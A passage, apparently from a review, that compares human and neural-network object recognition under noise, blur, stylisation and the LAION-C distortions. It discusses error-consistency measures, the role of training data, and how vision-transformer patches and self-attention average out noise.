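Grouping conditions by difficulty also fits the mistakes people make. The researchers compared which categories people confused in every pair of conditions. Errors were more alike between conditions of similar difficulty (an effect of 0.60 standard deviations) than between conditions with the same distortion (0.16). Human errors under mild noise may therefore have more in common with those under mild blur than with those under strong noise.

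#### Misclassification agreement

Alongside error consistency, Xu and colleagues use misclassification agreement, which measures whether two observers give the same wrong answer. It considers only images that both got wrong:

MA = (same wrong answers − expected)/(1 − expected)

Misclassification agreement compares two observers on the images they both got wrong. The observed share is the fraction of these images for which both named the same category. The share expected by chance is the product of the two observers' rates of using a category, summed over all 16 categories. If two observers both miss 100 images, give the same wrong answer for 28 and would do so for 10 by chance, their misclassification agreement is (0.28 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.20.

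Correcting for chance accounts for networks that repeat one answer under strong distortion. Suppose a network answers "bottle" for every image, and a person wrongly answers "bottle" for 6% of the images that both get wrong. Their answers match on 6% of those images, which is also the rate expected by chance, so their misclassification agreement is zero.

Error consistency and misclassification agreement can differ considerably. In the second eidolon set, where coherence is 0.3, people agreed comparatively little about which images were hard, but when two people missed the same mildly distorted image, they gave the same wrong answer unusually often. In the mild range, error consistency between people was similarly high for uniform noise and blur, but misclassification agreement was much higher for noise. Some noisy images apparently suggest a particular wrong category to most observers.

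#### How people's errors change with severity

When distortion was mild, people agreed with one another about equally under most types of distortion. Xu and colleagues infer that some photographs are ambiguous from the start and become unrecognisable to most people after slight distortion. Under severe distortion, agreement varied more from one type to another, and people gave the same wrong answer less often. Errors seemed to depend more on the observer than on the picture.

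Contrast was an exception, because people agreed strongly on which images they could recognise even at 5% contrast. This may be because the original photographs differ in contrast, so the same ones become hard to see for everybody.

The results for uniform noise show how much such findings depend on which noise levels are compared. Across all levels, error consistency between people dropped sharply in the severe range, but it changed only slightly when Xu and colleagues compared one representative level from each range. Their comparison of models also uses representative levels, so its results may depend on which levels were chosen.

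#### CNNs match people better at first, then vision transformers

Xu and colleagues tested 31 networks: 13 CNNs, nine networks that the paper classes as vision transformers, and nine vision-language models, mostly versions of CLIP. For each condition, they averaged a model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 would mean the model agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another.

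No model came close to that. Under mild distortion, CNNs and vision-language models matched people better than vision transformers did. Under severe distortion, vision transformers and vision-language models performed similarly, and both matched people better than CNNs did. These differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the result for CNNs and vision transformers, but its abstract, results and discussion all give the order reported here.

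| | Mild distortion | Severe distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | CNNs matched people well on both measures, vision transformers did not | CNNs' error consistency was close to zero |
| Blur | Vision transformers had higher error consistency than CNNs, unlike with any other distortion | CNNs' error consistency was close to zero, while vision-language models had exceptionally high values |
| Eidolon distortions | CNNs had higher error consistency than vision transformers | Vision transformers had a clear advantage |

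On stylised images, which count as severely distorted, people fairly often gave the same wrong answer as each other. Vision-language models tended to give those wrong answers too. CNNs had very low misclassification agreement under every severe distortion.

Xu and colleagues attribute the change to texture. Mild distortion leaves some texture intact. People may use this texture too, or texture and shape may lead to the same answers. Severe distortion removes fine texture, so networks that rely on it less might behave more like people. This explanation is plausible for blur, but the evidence that vision transformers rely less on texture because of their architecture is weak.

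Differences in accuracy offer another explanation. Vision transformers were often more accurate than people on mildly distorted images, which limits their κ, while a CNN with the same accuracy as people has no such limit. Under severe distortion, the CNNs' κ is limited instead. If a CNN guesses at the chance rate of 6.25% while people still score 40%, its κ cannot exceed 0.18. Dividing by the agreement between people does not remove either effect. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing networks at distortion levels where their accuracy equals that of people.

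The study also had only four observers in each graded condition, so its standard for agreement between people comes from just six pairs. An error in that standard affects every model's ratio. The effect is greatest under severe distortion, where agreement between people is low and a small change in the divisor can alter the ratio considerably.

The vision-transformer group is mixed as well. It contains four plain ViTs, three versions of Swin, MaxViT and EfficientNet, which is a CNN with a larger training set than the others. EfficientNet alone is unlikely to have produced the whole result, but the group comparison does not isolate plain vision transformers. CNNs of the same type, such as the ResNets, resembled one another more than they resembled other CNNs in how they matched people, but Xu and colleagues found no reliable pattern of this kind among the vision transformers. The change from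 mild to severe distortion is therefore best read as a finding about these particular networks. It needs confirmation with more observers and with plain ViTs on their own.

### Predicting human answers from a network's layers

All the comparisons so far use a network's final answer. A vision transformer may reach the same answer in an early layer for one image and only in its last layer for another, and the second image may also be harder for people. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested this idea with ViT-S and ViT-B on the benchmark's 17 image sets in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*.

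Both networks have 12 layers. Hu and colleagues took the class token's vector after each layer and passed it through the network's final normalisation and output layer. This gave 12 sets of probabilities for each image, as if the network had stopped after each layer in turn.

From these they calculated the probability and rank of the correct category, and the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when a network spreads probability over many categories. They summarised how each quantity developed in two ways, by adding its values over all the layers and by recording the layer at which it changed most.

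Suppose the correct category for one image ranks fourth in the first four of a network's twelve layers and first in the remaining eight. The reciprocal ranks add up to 4 × ¼ + 8 × 1 = 9. If the correct category for another image ranks fourth in the first ten layers and first only in the last two, the sum is 10 × ¼ + 2 × 1 = 4.5. The final rank is the same for both images, but the second has a lower sum because the correct category reached first rank much later.

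Hu and colleagues then fitted two statistical models to people's accuracy and response times. The baseline model used the entropy, probability and rank from the network's final layer, and accounted for differences between observers and, in the graded sets, the degradation level. The second model added one measure of how the network's answer developed across layers. For response times, they used only trials that people answered correctly.

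The additional measure improved the fit for many combinations of measure and image set, and the improvement remained when the baseline used a middle layer instead of the final one. The layers of a vision transformer therefore contain some information missing from its final output about which images people find hard. Accuracy was easier to predict than response time.

The paper shows the size of these effects for images only in charts. Its main measure, the Bayes factor, indicates how strongly the data favour one statistical model over another. With thousands of trials, even a tiny improvement can count as good evidence, so a Bayes factor that favours a model does not by itself show a large gain. For example, in a set of 5,120 answers (four observers with 1,280 trials each), a standard approximation called the Bayesian information criterion implies that one extra measure could reach a Bayes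 factor of 3 by making each observed answer about 0.1% more probable on average, such as by raising a predicted probability from 0.700 to 0.7007.

The early readings may also be unreliable, because training adjusts the output layer to interpret the last layer's vector, not earlier ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that vision transformers have less reason than language models to build up an answer gradually in one vector, though they cite earlier work which found that class information does accumulate across layers. The images also had no predetermined tempting wrong answer, so the researchers could not test, as they had with language models, whether the networks first favour a mistake and then correct it.

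### Differences between individual people

People differ in how they identify objects, and the same person may answer differently on another occasion. Comparing a network with the average person can hide this variation. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, measured both kinds in an experiment with 398 people. Their images came from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, such as a plate on a bed. Kul and Wills added no noise, blur or stylisation, so the study concerns difficult photographs rather than degraded ones.

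Participants saw each image for 50 milliseconds and assigned it to one of nine categories. They averaged 86% accuracy, compared with about 87% for a large vision transformer, 90% for a base-size one with smaller patches and 92% for CoCa, a model trained on images and text. When people repeated the test, their median agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.85 on a kappa scale, so even a perfect model of one person could not be expected to match every answer that person gives. Agreement between different people was slightly lower.

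Agreement with people, measured by kappa, was between 0.77 and 0.82 for the two vision transformers and CoCa, and between 0.59 and 0.70 for the CNNs. The base transformer agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another, and CoCa agreed slightly better. These values are not comparable with the error consistency of 0.2 to 0.3 on the benchmark, because the images, display time and number of categories differ. Kul and Wills also found that agreement rose with model accuracy. The vision transformers had larger training sets than the CNNs, so their higher agreement with people may not come from their architecture.

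The researchers recorded which of the nine categories each person recognised better, worse or equally well, and found 103 patterns in the first session. The most common pattern was equal performance on all nine categories, which 65% of people showed in the first session and 80% in the second, although 40% changed their pattern between sessions. CoCa was the only model that showed the most common human pattern. The vision transformers matched or exceeded the average person's accuracy, but their strengths and weaknesses across categories did not appear among the human patterns.

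That result depends partly on how Kul and Wills chose the categories. They selected some that CNNs classified well and some that CNNs classified poorly, without considering how hard people found them, so uneven results for the CNNs were almost guaranteed. An observer that scores close to 100% on everything will also tend to perform equally across categories, whatever information it uses. The same approach could be more informative with noisy or stylised images, where people make enough mistakes for individual patterns to emerge, but the benchmark has too few observers for this, with only four per graded set.

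## Training data as an explanation

Most of the vision transformers that rival people in accuracy were trained on far more images than the CNNs that fall behind. Their robustness could therefore come from their training data rather than their architecture. The simplest version of this explanation is that a network copes with noise because it has already seen noisy images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this idea on CNNs in 2018, two years before the vision transformer appeared, by adding distorted images to the training set.

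### Training on noise and blur

Geirhos and colleagues trained copies of a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet photographs from the 16 benchmark categories, each copy with a different distortion or mixture of distortions. They chose each image's degradation level at random from the levels used in the test.

Every network trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin, so an ordinary CNN can learn to recognise objects in very noisy images. But this ability hardly carried over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise. Training on uniform noise helped just as little with salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look much alike to people.

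Training on a wider range of distortions did not make networks robust to an unfamiliar kind of noise. Two more networks each trained on eight distortions, including one of the two kinds of noise but not the other. Both became accurate on all eight but scored only 11 to 14% on the noise left out, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The human observers had probably never seen most of these distortions either, so their results show that broader robustness is possible.

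Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found that noise training can have wider benefits. They mixed photographs with two kinds of noise, varying the photograph's proportion from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the photograph). Gaussian noise changed each pixel independently, with values that followed a bell curve. The other kind had the same balance of coarse and fine structure as a natural image, so it formed cloudy patches. The table gives the proportion of photograph needed for 50% accuracy, so a lower value means greater tolerance of noise.

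| | Gaussian noise | Patchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| 8 CNNs with ordinary training | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People tolerated more Gaussian noise and more patchy noise than the CNNs did. Patchy noise was the harder kind for people, but Gaussian noise was harder for seven of the eight CNNs. Those seven evidently did little averaging over neighbouring pixels, which would have reduced independent noise.

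Jang and colleagues then took a VGG-19 already trained to classify ordinary photographs and trained it further on clean images and both kinds of noisy image. The clean images were important because training at a single noise level made the network worse at recognising clean ones. After the mixed training, the network tolerated more noise than any of the 20 people and, like them, performed worse with patchy noise than with Gaussian noise.

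Training on noisy images also made the network better at predicting which images people would find hard. Another 20 observers watched 800 pictures emerge slowly from Gaussian noise and stopped each one when they recognised the object. The correlation between human and network thresholds for individual images was 0.24 for a VGG-19 trained only on clean images and 0.53 for the noise-trained version. Squared, these correlations mean that the network accounted for about 6% of the variation before noise training and 28% after it. The correlation between two halves of the human group was 0.94, so the noise-trained network still did not account for most of the variation that people shared.

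Unlike the 2018 networks, a VGG-19 trained on Gaussian noise also improved on salt-and-pepper noise. A version trained on both of Jang and colleagues' noise types, Gaussian and patchy, did better on high-pass filtered images, and another version was better at recognising vehicles in rain, snow or fog. However, training on only one of the two noise types did not help with the other. The wider transfer may have occurred because this network had already learned to recognise ordinary photographs before it was trained on noise, whereas the 2018 networks were trained from scratch. The two studies also used different architectures and kinds of noise, so the cause remains uncertain.

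Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) extended the comparison to blur in a conference abstract, *Better Models Through Worse Images*. They measured the levels of blur and noise at which people could recognise 800 images, with 20 people per condition, and compared these thresholds with those of AlexNet and VGG-19 networks trained on degraded images. Blur training had the broadest benefit, improving tolerance of both blur and noise. Noise training helped greatly with noise and modestly with blur. Training on snow, fog and rain or on mild noise had weaker effects, which suggests that the severity of the training images matters more than how natural they look. Every kind of degradation training brought the networks' thresholds closer to the human ones, and noise training brought them closest. The abstract gives no figures for these effects.

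#### Vision transformers trained on distorted images

All three of these studies used only CNNs. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, trained vision transformers on distorted images, though they did not compare them with people. They started with two copies of a ViT-B/16 pretrained by DINO, a method that needs no category labels. One copy, the teacher, processes a clean image and does not change during training. The other, the student, processes a distorted version of the same image and learns to produce the same internal vectors as the teacher. This kind of training is called distillation, and here it minimises

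L = L_class + L_patch + 50 × L_attention

L_class is the squared distance between the two class tokens. L_patch is the average squared distance between the vectors of corresponding patches. L_attention measures how differently the two class tokens distribute their attention over the patches in the last layer. It has a weight of 50 because its values are much smaller than those of the other two terms.

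The researchers then fine-tuned the student on labelled, distorted images from 100 ImageNet categories. The table compares the student with a ViT that had the same pretraining and fine-tuning but no distillation.

| Distortion | Fine-tuning only | Distillation, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 82.6% | 84.6% |
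| Blur, σ = 5 | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Blur, σ = 9 | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| 90% of pixels removed | 78.3% | 81.9% |

Fine-tuning on the distortion was enough for high accuracy, and distillation added one to four percentage points. Most of that improvement came from matching the class token. With that as the only distillation term, accuracy under the stronger noise was 84.1%.

Blur was the only graded distortion on which people still beat the best models in 2021, which makes the blur results striking. People in the benchmark could recognise only some of the objects at a blur close to the stronger one here. The viewing conditions and categories differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a vision transformer can clearly learn to extract a lot of information from a heavily blurred image.

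Alexis and colleagues trained a separate network for each distortion and tested it on that distortion. Their results therefore do not show whether a vision transformer trained on one kind of noise can handle another, which the 2018 CNNs failed to do.

### Better generalisation or familiar distortions

Models trained on web-scale datasets are often more robust than models trained only on ImageNet, even though nobody deliberately adds the benchmark's distortions to those datasets. The huge variety of images may teach a network features that survive many kinds of distortion, including new ones. Alternatively, the web may contain plenty of noisy, blurred and stylised pictures, which would give a web-scale model the same advantage that the 2018 networks had on the distortion they trained on. Both explanations can be partly true, but only a model that generalises better should do well on a distortion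 missing from its training set.

#### Sketches and paintings in the training set

The most direct evidence concerns artistic style. CLIP recognises sketches and paintings much better than networks trained on ImageNet do. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether close matches in the training data explain this. They used LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training images. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training set and 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

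That difference alone does not prove that the duplicates helped, since common kinds of sketch may be easier to recognise. The researchers therefore removed the close matches from LAION and retrained CLIP. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. For example, if the best ImageNet match for a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, they would remove every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch.

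After this step, the web images contained no closer matches to the test set than ImageNet did. The retrained CLIP, which used a ViT-B/32, lost accuracy on some test sets but stayed accurate overall. Close matches to the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

Deleting near-copies of one violin sketch still leaves millions of other sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, instead removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. By a strict criterion, renditions made up at least 7.9% of a deduplicated version of LAION, or about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They also made up at least 6.4% of one of the training sets from the 2023 study, from which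 matches to the test images had supposedly been removed.

The team then trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs and found that it was noticeably worse at recognising renditions. Together, the two studies suggest that CLIP benefits greatly from having seen sketches but does not need to have seen a nearly identical one. Its success with renditions is therefore partly due to familiarity with the style.

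This is only indirect evidence about the benchmark's stylised images. The 2024 study defined renditions by their flat or simplified textures, whereas stylised images have the dense texture of a painting. Neither study removed noisy or blurred photographs from the training set.

#### Noise and blur in the training set

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that noise and blur are no longer new to models trained on web-scale data. They searched LAION-400M for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images for all four groups of corruptions: noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts such as compression.

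Li and colleagues also measured how far ImageNet-C is from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID converts the images in two collections into feature vectors, here with a CLIP-trained ViT-B, and compares the average and spread of the vectors. A distance of zero would mean that the two collections have the same average and spread. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, the new test set they designed to be unfamiliar.

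These findings show that web-scale models have seen noise and blur, but not how much or how severe it was. Noise in web photographs is presumably much milder than the strongest noise in the benchmark, and Parde and colleagues found that CNNs trained on mild noise were far less robust than those trained on strong noise. Seeing a distortion often in training also does not guarantee that a model will handle it well. Blurred photographs must be common on the web, yet people still did better than models on blurred images in 2021.

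A more direct test would follow the 2024 study and retrain a model on web images without the noisy and blurred ones. Li and colleagues instead kept the models unchanged and invented distortions that were unlikely to appear on the web.

### New distortions for web-scale models

LAION-C has six artificial distortions, each at five levels. Li and colleagues applied them to 4,368 photographs, 273 for each of 16 broad categories, producing 131,040 test images. The categories differ from those in the 2021 benchmark and include fish, fruit, musical instruments and tools. The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, which is normally kept out of training, so ImageNet-trained networks lose a possible advantage they had on the older benchmark.

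The team tested 58 models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the 2021 benchmark, and the person then had two seconds to choose a category. People practised beforehand with different distortions and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The longer display makes this a better test of whether models outperform people who have time to look at the image.

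#### Accuracy by distortion

*LAION-C* mainly compares the best model with the best person on each distortion. The table gives their scores, averaged over the five levels, along with the average for people. The best model is the highest scorer among the 18 whose results the paper lists individually.

| Distortion | What it does to the image | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
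| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
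| Stickers | Covers the image with small patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the best model and the best person were within five percentage points of each other. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, the best person beat every model. On the other three distortions, the best model was ahead by 18 to 41 points.

The best person's score is a demanding but unstable standard. Each person saw only two distortions, so about six people saw each distortion. With 300 trials per person and distortion, chance alone produces a standard error of up to 2.9 percentage points, so the highest of six scores will tend to be inflated by luck. The paper's overall score for the best human observer, 55.2%, is the average of the six best scores rather than one person's result.

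EVA02-L, a large vision transformer that learned partly by predicting hidden parts of images, beat the average person on all six distortions. Two plain vision transformers, a ViT-L with OpenAI's CLIP pretraining and a ViT-H pretrained on LAION-2B, averaged about 58% and 57%, compared with 47% for people, but both did worse than the average person on the Glitched and Stickers distortions.

These results are evidence of real generalisation, since the models coped with strange distortions about as well as people did, though it is less certain how strange the distortions were to the models. Photo mosaics and glitch effects are familiar styles in digital art, so a collection of billions of web images may well include some. Models also do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that its distortions are less familiar. But people find LAION-C hard too, so the lower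 scores may reflect its difficulty instead.

Training to predict the hidden parts of an image may also have prepared some models for Stickers and Geometric Shapes. It gives them practice in recognising partly covered objects, and Li and colleagues suggest that this explains the models' success when something blocks the view. BEiT-v2-L, another transformer trained on hidden patches, fits this explanation only in part, because it scored 43.8% on Stickers but 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

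The background may also help models recognise objects. At the strongest level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object on average, so a model that still identifies a boat correctly may be using the surrounding water rather than the boat itself.

#### Fine-tuning on the new distortions

To check whether the distorted images still contained enough information to be recognisable, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions.

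| Images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The improvement shows that the images contain enough information and that the ViT-H was not using all of it. After fine-tuning, the model was more accurate than the best person on every distortion. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, its accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The sizes of the gains for Geometric Shapes and Stickers are less reliable because the paper's accuracies for the separate levels do not average to its overall figures.

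The experiment also shows how much familiarity with a distortion can matter for a vision transformer, even one pretrained on about two billion images. If web-scale training data included many images with a particular distortion, they could raise accuracy much as fine-tuning did, and the test result would then be a poor guide to performance on new distortions. Li and colleagues could not measure transfer to a new distortion because they fine-tuned on all six at once. Leaving one out of fine-tuning, as Geirhos and colleagues did in 2018, would show whether vision transformers with web-scale pretraining learn something more general than the early CNNs did.

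#### Whether the errors are human-like

Models with high accuracy on LAION-C did not make human-like errors. Li and colleagues report error consistency (κ) between models and people of 0 to 0.4, although their chart caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. They conclude that newer models have become more accurate but not more like people, and that they probably succeed by using different information.

These values warrant caution because no two people saw the same image, so there is no κ between people to compare them with. The paper also describes comparing each model with a single list of all human answers. If that calculation pooled easy and hard levels, the reported κ is probably too high.

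#### Multimodal models

Li and colleagues also used a sample of 48,000 LAION-C images to test two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept both images and text. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the human average of 47.0% but below the best vision transformers. People did better than both models on Mosaic and Glitched. On Mosaic, the average person scored 50.8%, GPT-4o 42.8% and Gemini 34.9%. When GPT-4o made mistakes on Stickers, it typically named something shown on one of the stickers instead of the object in the larger picture.

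Later work on vision-language models gives a mixed account of their robustness and does not settle how they compare with people. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes these models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because they are trained on so many examples, and therefore concentrates on noise, blur and snow, which affect them more. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes modern models as still sensitive to noise, blur, weather and compression.

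The second paper also finds that models give almost the same answers to many questions in broad benchmarks whether or not the image is corrupted, so an average over all questions can make a model seem more robust than it is. Comparing current multimodal models with people would require images hard enough to change the answers, as LAION-C's are.

### The number of training images

If web-scale training improves robustness, the benefit could come from the number of images or from what they show. The individual results in *LAION-C* suggest that the number of images alone does not determine the benefit.

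| Model | Pretraining images | Average on LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-H, 14-pixel patches | LAION-2B | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, a CNN | LAION-2B | 54.8% |
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | ImageNet-21K | 47.1% |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches | LAION-2B | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50, a CNN | ImageNet-1K | 19.9% |

The ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K was as accurate as the average person, without any web-scale training. It also beat the ViT-B pretrained on LAION-2B by almost 11 points, although LAION-2B has more than 100 times as many images. This means that a very large training set cannot make up for every other difference between models. It does not mean that the additional images did harm, because the two models also differ in patch size and training method. Among the models with LAION-2B pretraining, the largest CNN came within three points of the ViT-H, which suggests that scale can make a CNN robust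 too.

The 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues separates the effect of the number of training images from that of their content more cleanly, because it changed only the training images. The researchers took about 200 million web images and removed the half least similar to six ImageNet-based test sets. CLIP performed about as well when trained on the remaining 100 million as on the full set. Removing the images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy on that test much more than removing the same number at random. For these tests, the relevance of the images mattered more than their number. The tests covered sketches, other renditions and unusual photographs, so the result may not hold for noise.

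Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) varied the training of vision transformers more systematically in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, but they studied how strongly people notice a distortion rather than object recognition. They used TID2013, a collection of 25 photographs, each distorted in 24 ways at five levels, with human ratings of the results. For each pair of original and distorted images, they measured the distance between a vision transformer's two output vectors. They then calculated how well the ranking of these distances matched the ranking of the human ratings.

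Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference to agreement with people when the total number of images processed stayed the same. Agreement fell when the same images were repeated more often, and when researchers used a larger model, stronger regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting) or stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images). Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately also tended to agree less with the human ratings.

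Lower agreement on this task does not imply poorer object recognition. If adding noise to a photograph barely changed a network's output, the network would recognise the object reliably but predict poorly how noisy the picture looks to people. People can immediately see that a picture is noisy and still recognise the object in it.

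## Patches and self-attention as an explanation

Training data cannot explain every difference in robustness, because networks trained on the same images still differ. Two parts of a vision transformer might help it resist noise in particular. Its first layer combines all the pixels in a 16 × 16 patch, and self-attention then mixes information from many patches. Both steps can average their inputs, which reduces noise that is independent between pixels.

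### Averaging noise within a patch

The patch projection multiplies each pixel by a learned weight and adds up the results. Each set of weights is a template that gives a large response when the patch resembles it. A convolutional filter does the same over a smaller area, often 3 × 3 pixels.

The following calculation illustrates what the larger area could achieve. It is not a measurement of a trained network. Suppose part of an object forms a coarse pattern in which every pixel is 0.05 lighter or darker than mid-grey, on the scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A matching template has a weight of +1 for the lighter pixels and −1 for the darker ones, so over N pixels the pattern adds 0.05 × N to the response. Independent noise with standard deviation s adds a random amount with a standard deviation of s × √N, because the variances of independent numbers add up. Therefore

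signal-to-noise ratio = 0.05N/(s√N) = (0.05/s) × √N

A 3 × 3 filter improves the ratio threefold over a single pixel, and a 16 × 16 patch improves it sixteenfold. The table uses the benchmark's uniform noise at a width of 0.35, where s is about 0.20. It includes a 7 × 7 filter because ResNet-50, the most common CNN in these comparisons, has filters of that size in its first layer.

| | One pixel | 3 × 3 filter | 7 × 7 filter | 16 × 16 patch |
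|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the pattern | 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.45 | 12.8 |
| Standard deviation from noise | 0.20 | 0.61 | 1.41 | 3.23 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Chance that noise reverses the sign of the response | 43% | 23% | 4% | below 0.01% |

A patch can improve the signal-to-noise ratio at most sixteenfold, and only if the pattern fills it. A thin line that crosses just 16 of the 256 pixels gains at most fourfold. Combining a pixel's three colour values does not help, because the benchmark adds noise to greyscale images, so all three carry the same error.

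The architecture also does not force the network to average. In ViT-B/16, a patch's vector has as many entries as the patch has pixel values, which is enough to keep them all separate. Whether the templates are coarse depends on training. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, compares the learned templates of a ViT with the early filters of AlexNet. Both contain stripes and edges in particular directions, but the ViT's are spread over a larger area. The ViT's templates are not plain averages, but the calculation works for any template that matches a pattern across the whole patch.

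CNNs can also average over large areas, but they need more steps. Two successive layers of 3 × 3 filters cover 5 × 5 pixels, and eight layers cover 17 × 17. If those layers only multiplied and added, they could reproduce the 16 × 16 template exactly. But most CNNs apply an activation function after each layer, typically one that replaces negative values with zero, so the noise no longer cancels. In the example, a 3 × 3 filter that averages its pixels still leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.067. After the negative values are replaced with zero, a blank grey area has an average response of about 0.027 instead of zero, which is more than half of the 0.05 that the pattern would produce without noise.

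Training on clean photographs does not teach a CNN to correct for this offset. Training on noisy images can teach it to subtract the offset, which may partly explain why noise-trained CNNs tolerated more noise than people did. The patch calculation therefore suggests why a ViT might have an advantage without noise training, but it does not show that a CNN cannot match it.

### Self-attention as averaging between patches

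Because self-attention takes a weighted average over the patches, it can reduce noise as well. If the noise in the patches' values is independent and has a standard deviation of s, the noise in the average is

s × √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

where the a's are the attention weights. A patch that gives itself a weight of 0.5 and ten others 0.05 each reduces the noise by almost half. Equal weights on all 196 patches would reduce it fourteenfold. But an equal average of 196 patches, each itself an average of 16 × 16 pixels, is just the average brightness of the whole picture. The noise would be almost gone, and so would the object. Useful averaging has to combine patches that show similar things, and attention can do this because its weights depend on the image.

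Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, describe self-attention as a trainable form of spatial smoothing. Like blurring, smoothing is a low-pass filter. For example, if a row of four patches has values of 5, 3, 5 and 3, and each value is averaged with the row's mean of 4, the values become 4.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 3.5. The mean stays the same, but the difference between neighbours halves.

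To check whether trained networks do this, Park and Kim applied a Fourier transform to the grid of vectors before and after each step. They mainly compared ResNet-50 with very small versions of ViT, Swin and PiT, another relative of the ViT. On ImageNet, the ViT's self-attention steps almost always weakened high frequencies relative to low ones, while the small networks that process each vector separately strengthened them, as did the ResNet's convolutions. Self-attention also reduced the variance between positions, while convolutions increased it. In the ViT's first few layers, however, self-attention strengthened high frequencies, so the smoothing began only later in the network.

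In these measurements, "high frequency" means rapid change across the grid of patches. With 16-pixel patches, the fastest possible pattern alternates from one patch to the next, repeating every 32 pixels of the original image. Self-attention doesn't receive individual pixels, so it can only smooth the noise that remains after the patch projection.

Park and Kim therefore also tested the complete networks on noisy images. They added random noise restricted to a narrow band of spatial frequencies and measured how much accuracy fell. The ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise, whereas the ViT resisted it but was vulnerable to low-frequency noise. The paper shows the results in plots, with few exact values.

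This result matters for the benchmark because uniform noise is mostly high-frequency. Only a sixteenth of its variance lies below a quarter of the maximum frequency in both directions, so a ViT should handle it better than a ResNet. The ViT's pattern also resembles that of the people Jang and colleagues tested, who, unlike most of the CNNs, found patchy noise harder than pixel noise. The similarity is only suggestive, since Park and Kim tested no people and the two studies used different noise.

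Smoothing can also help networks without self-attention. Park and Kim cite earlier work in which a fixed 2 × 2 averaging step made CNNs more accurate and more robust. The averaging also doesn't need to cover the whole image. In one experiment, they limited each patch's attention to a window of its neighbours and trained the networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories. A 5 × 5 window gave better accuracy than attention over the full 8 × 8 grid. A 3 × 3 window was about as accurate as 5 × 5 on clean images but clearly less robust to corruption. They conclude that self-attention helps because its weights adapt to the image, not because it connects distant patches.

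#### Whether the smoothing is inevitable

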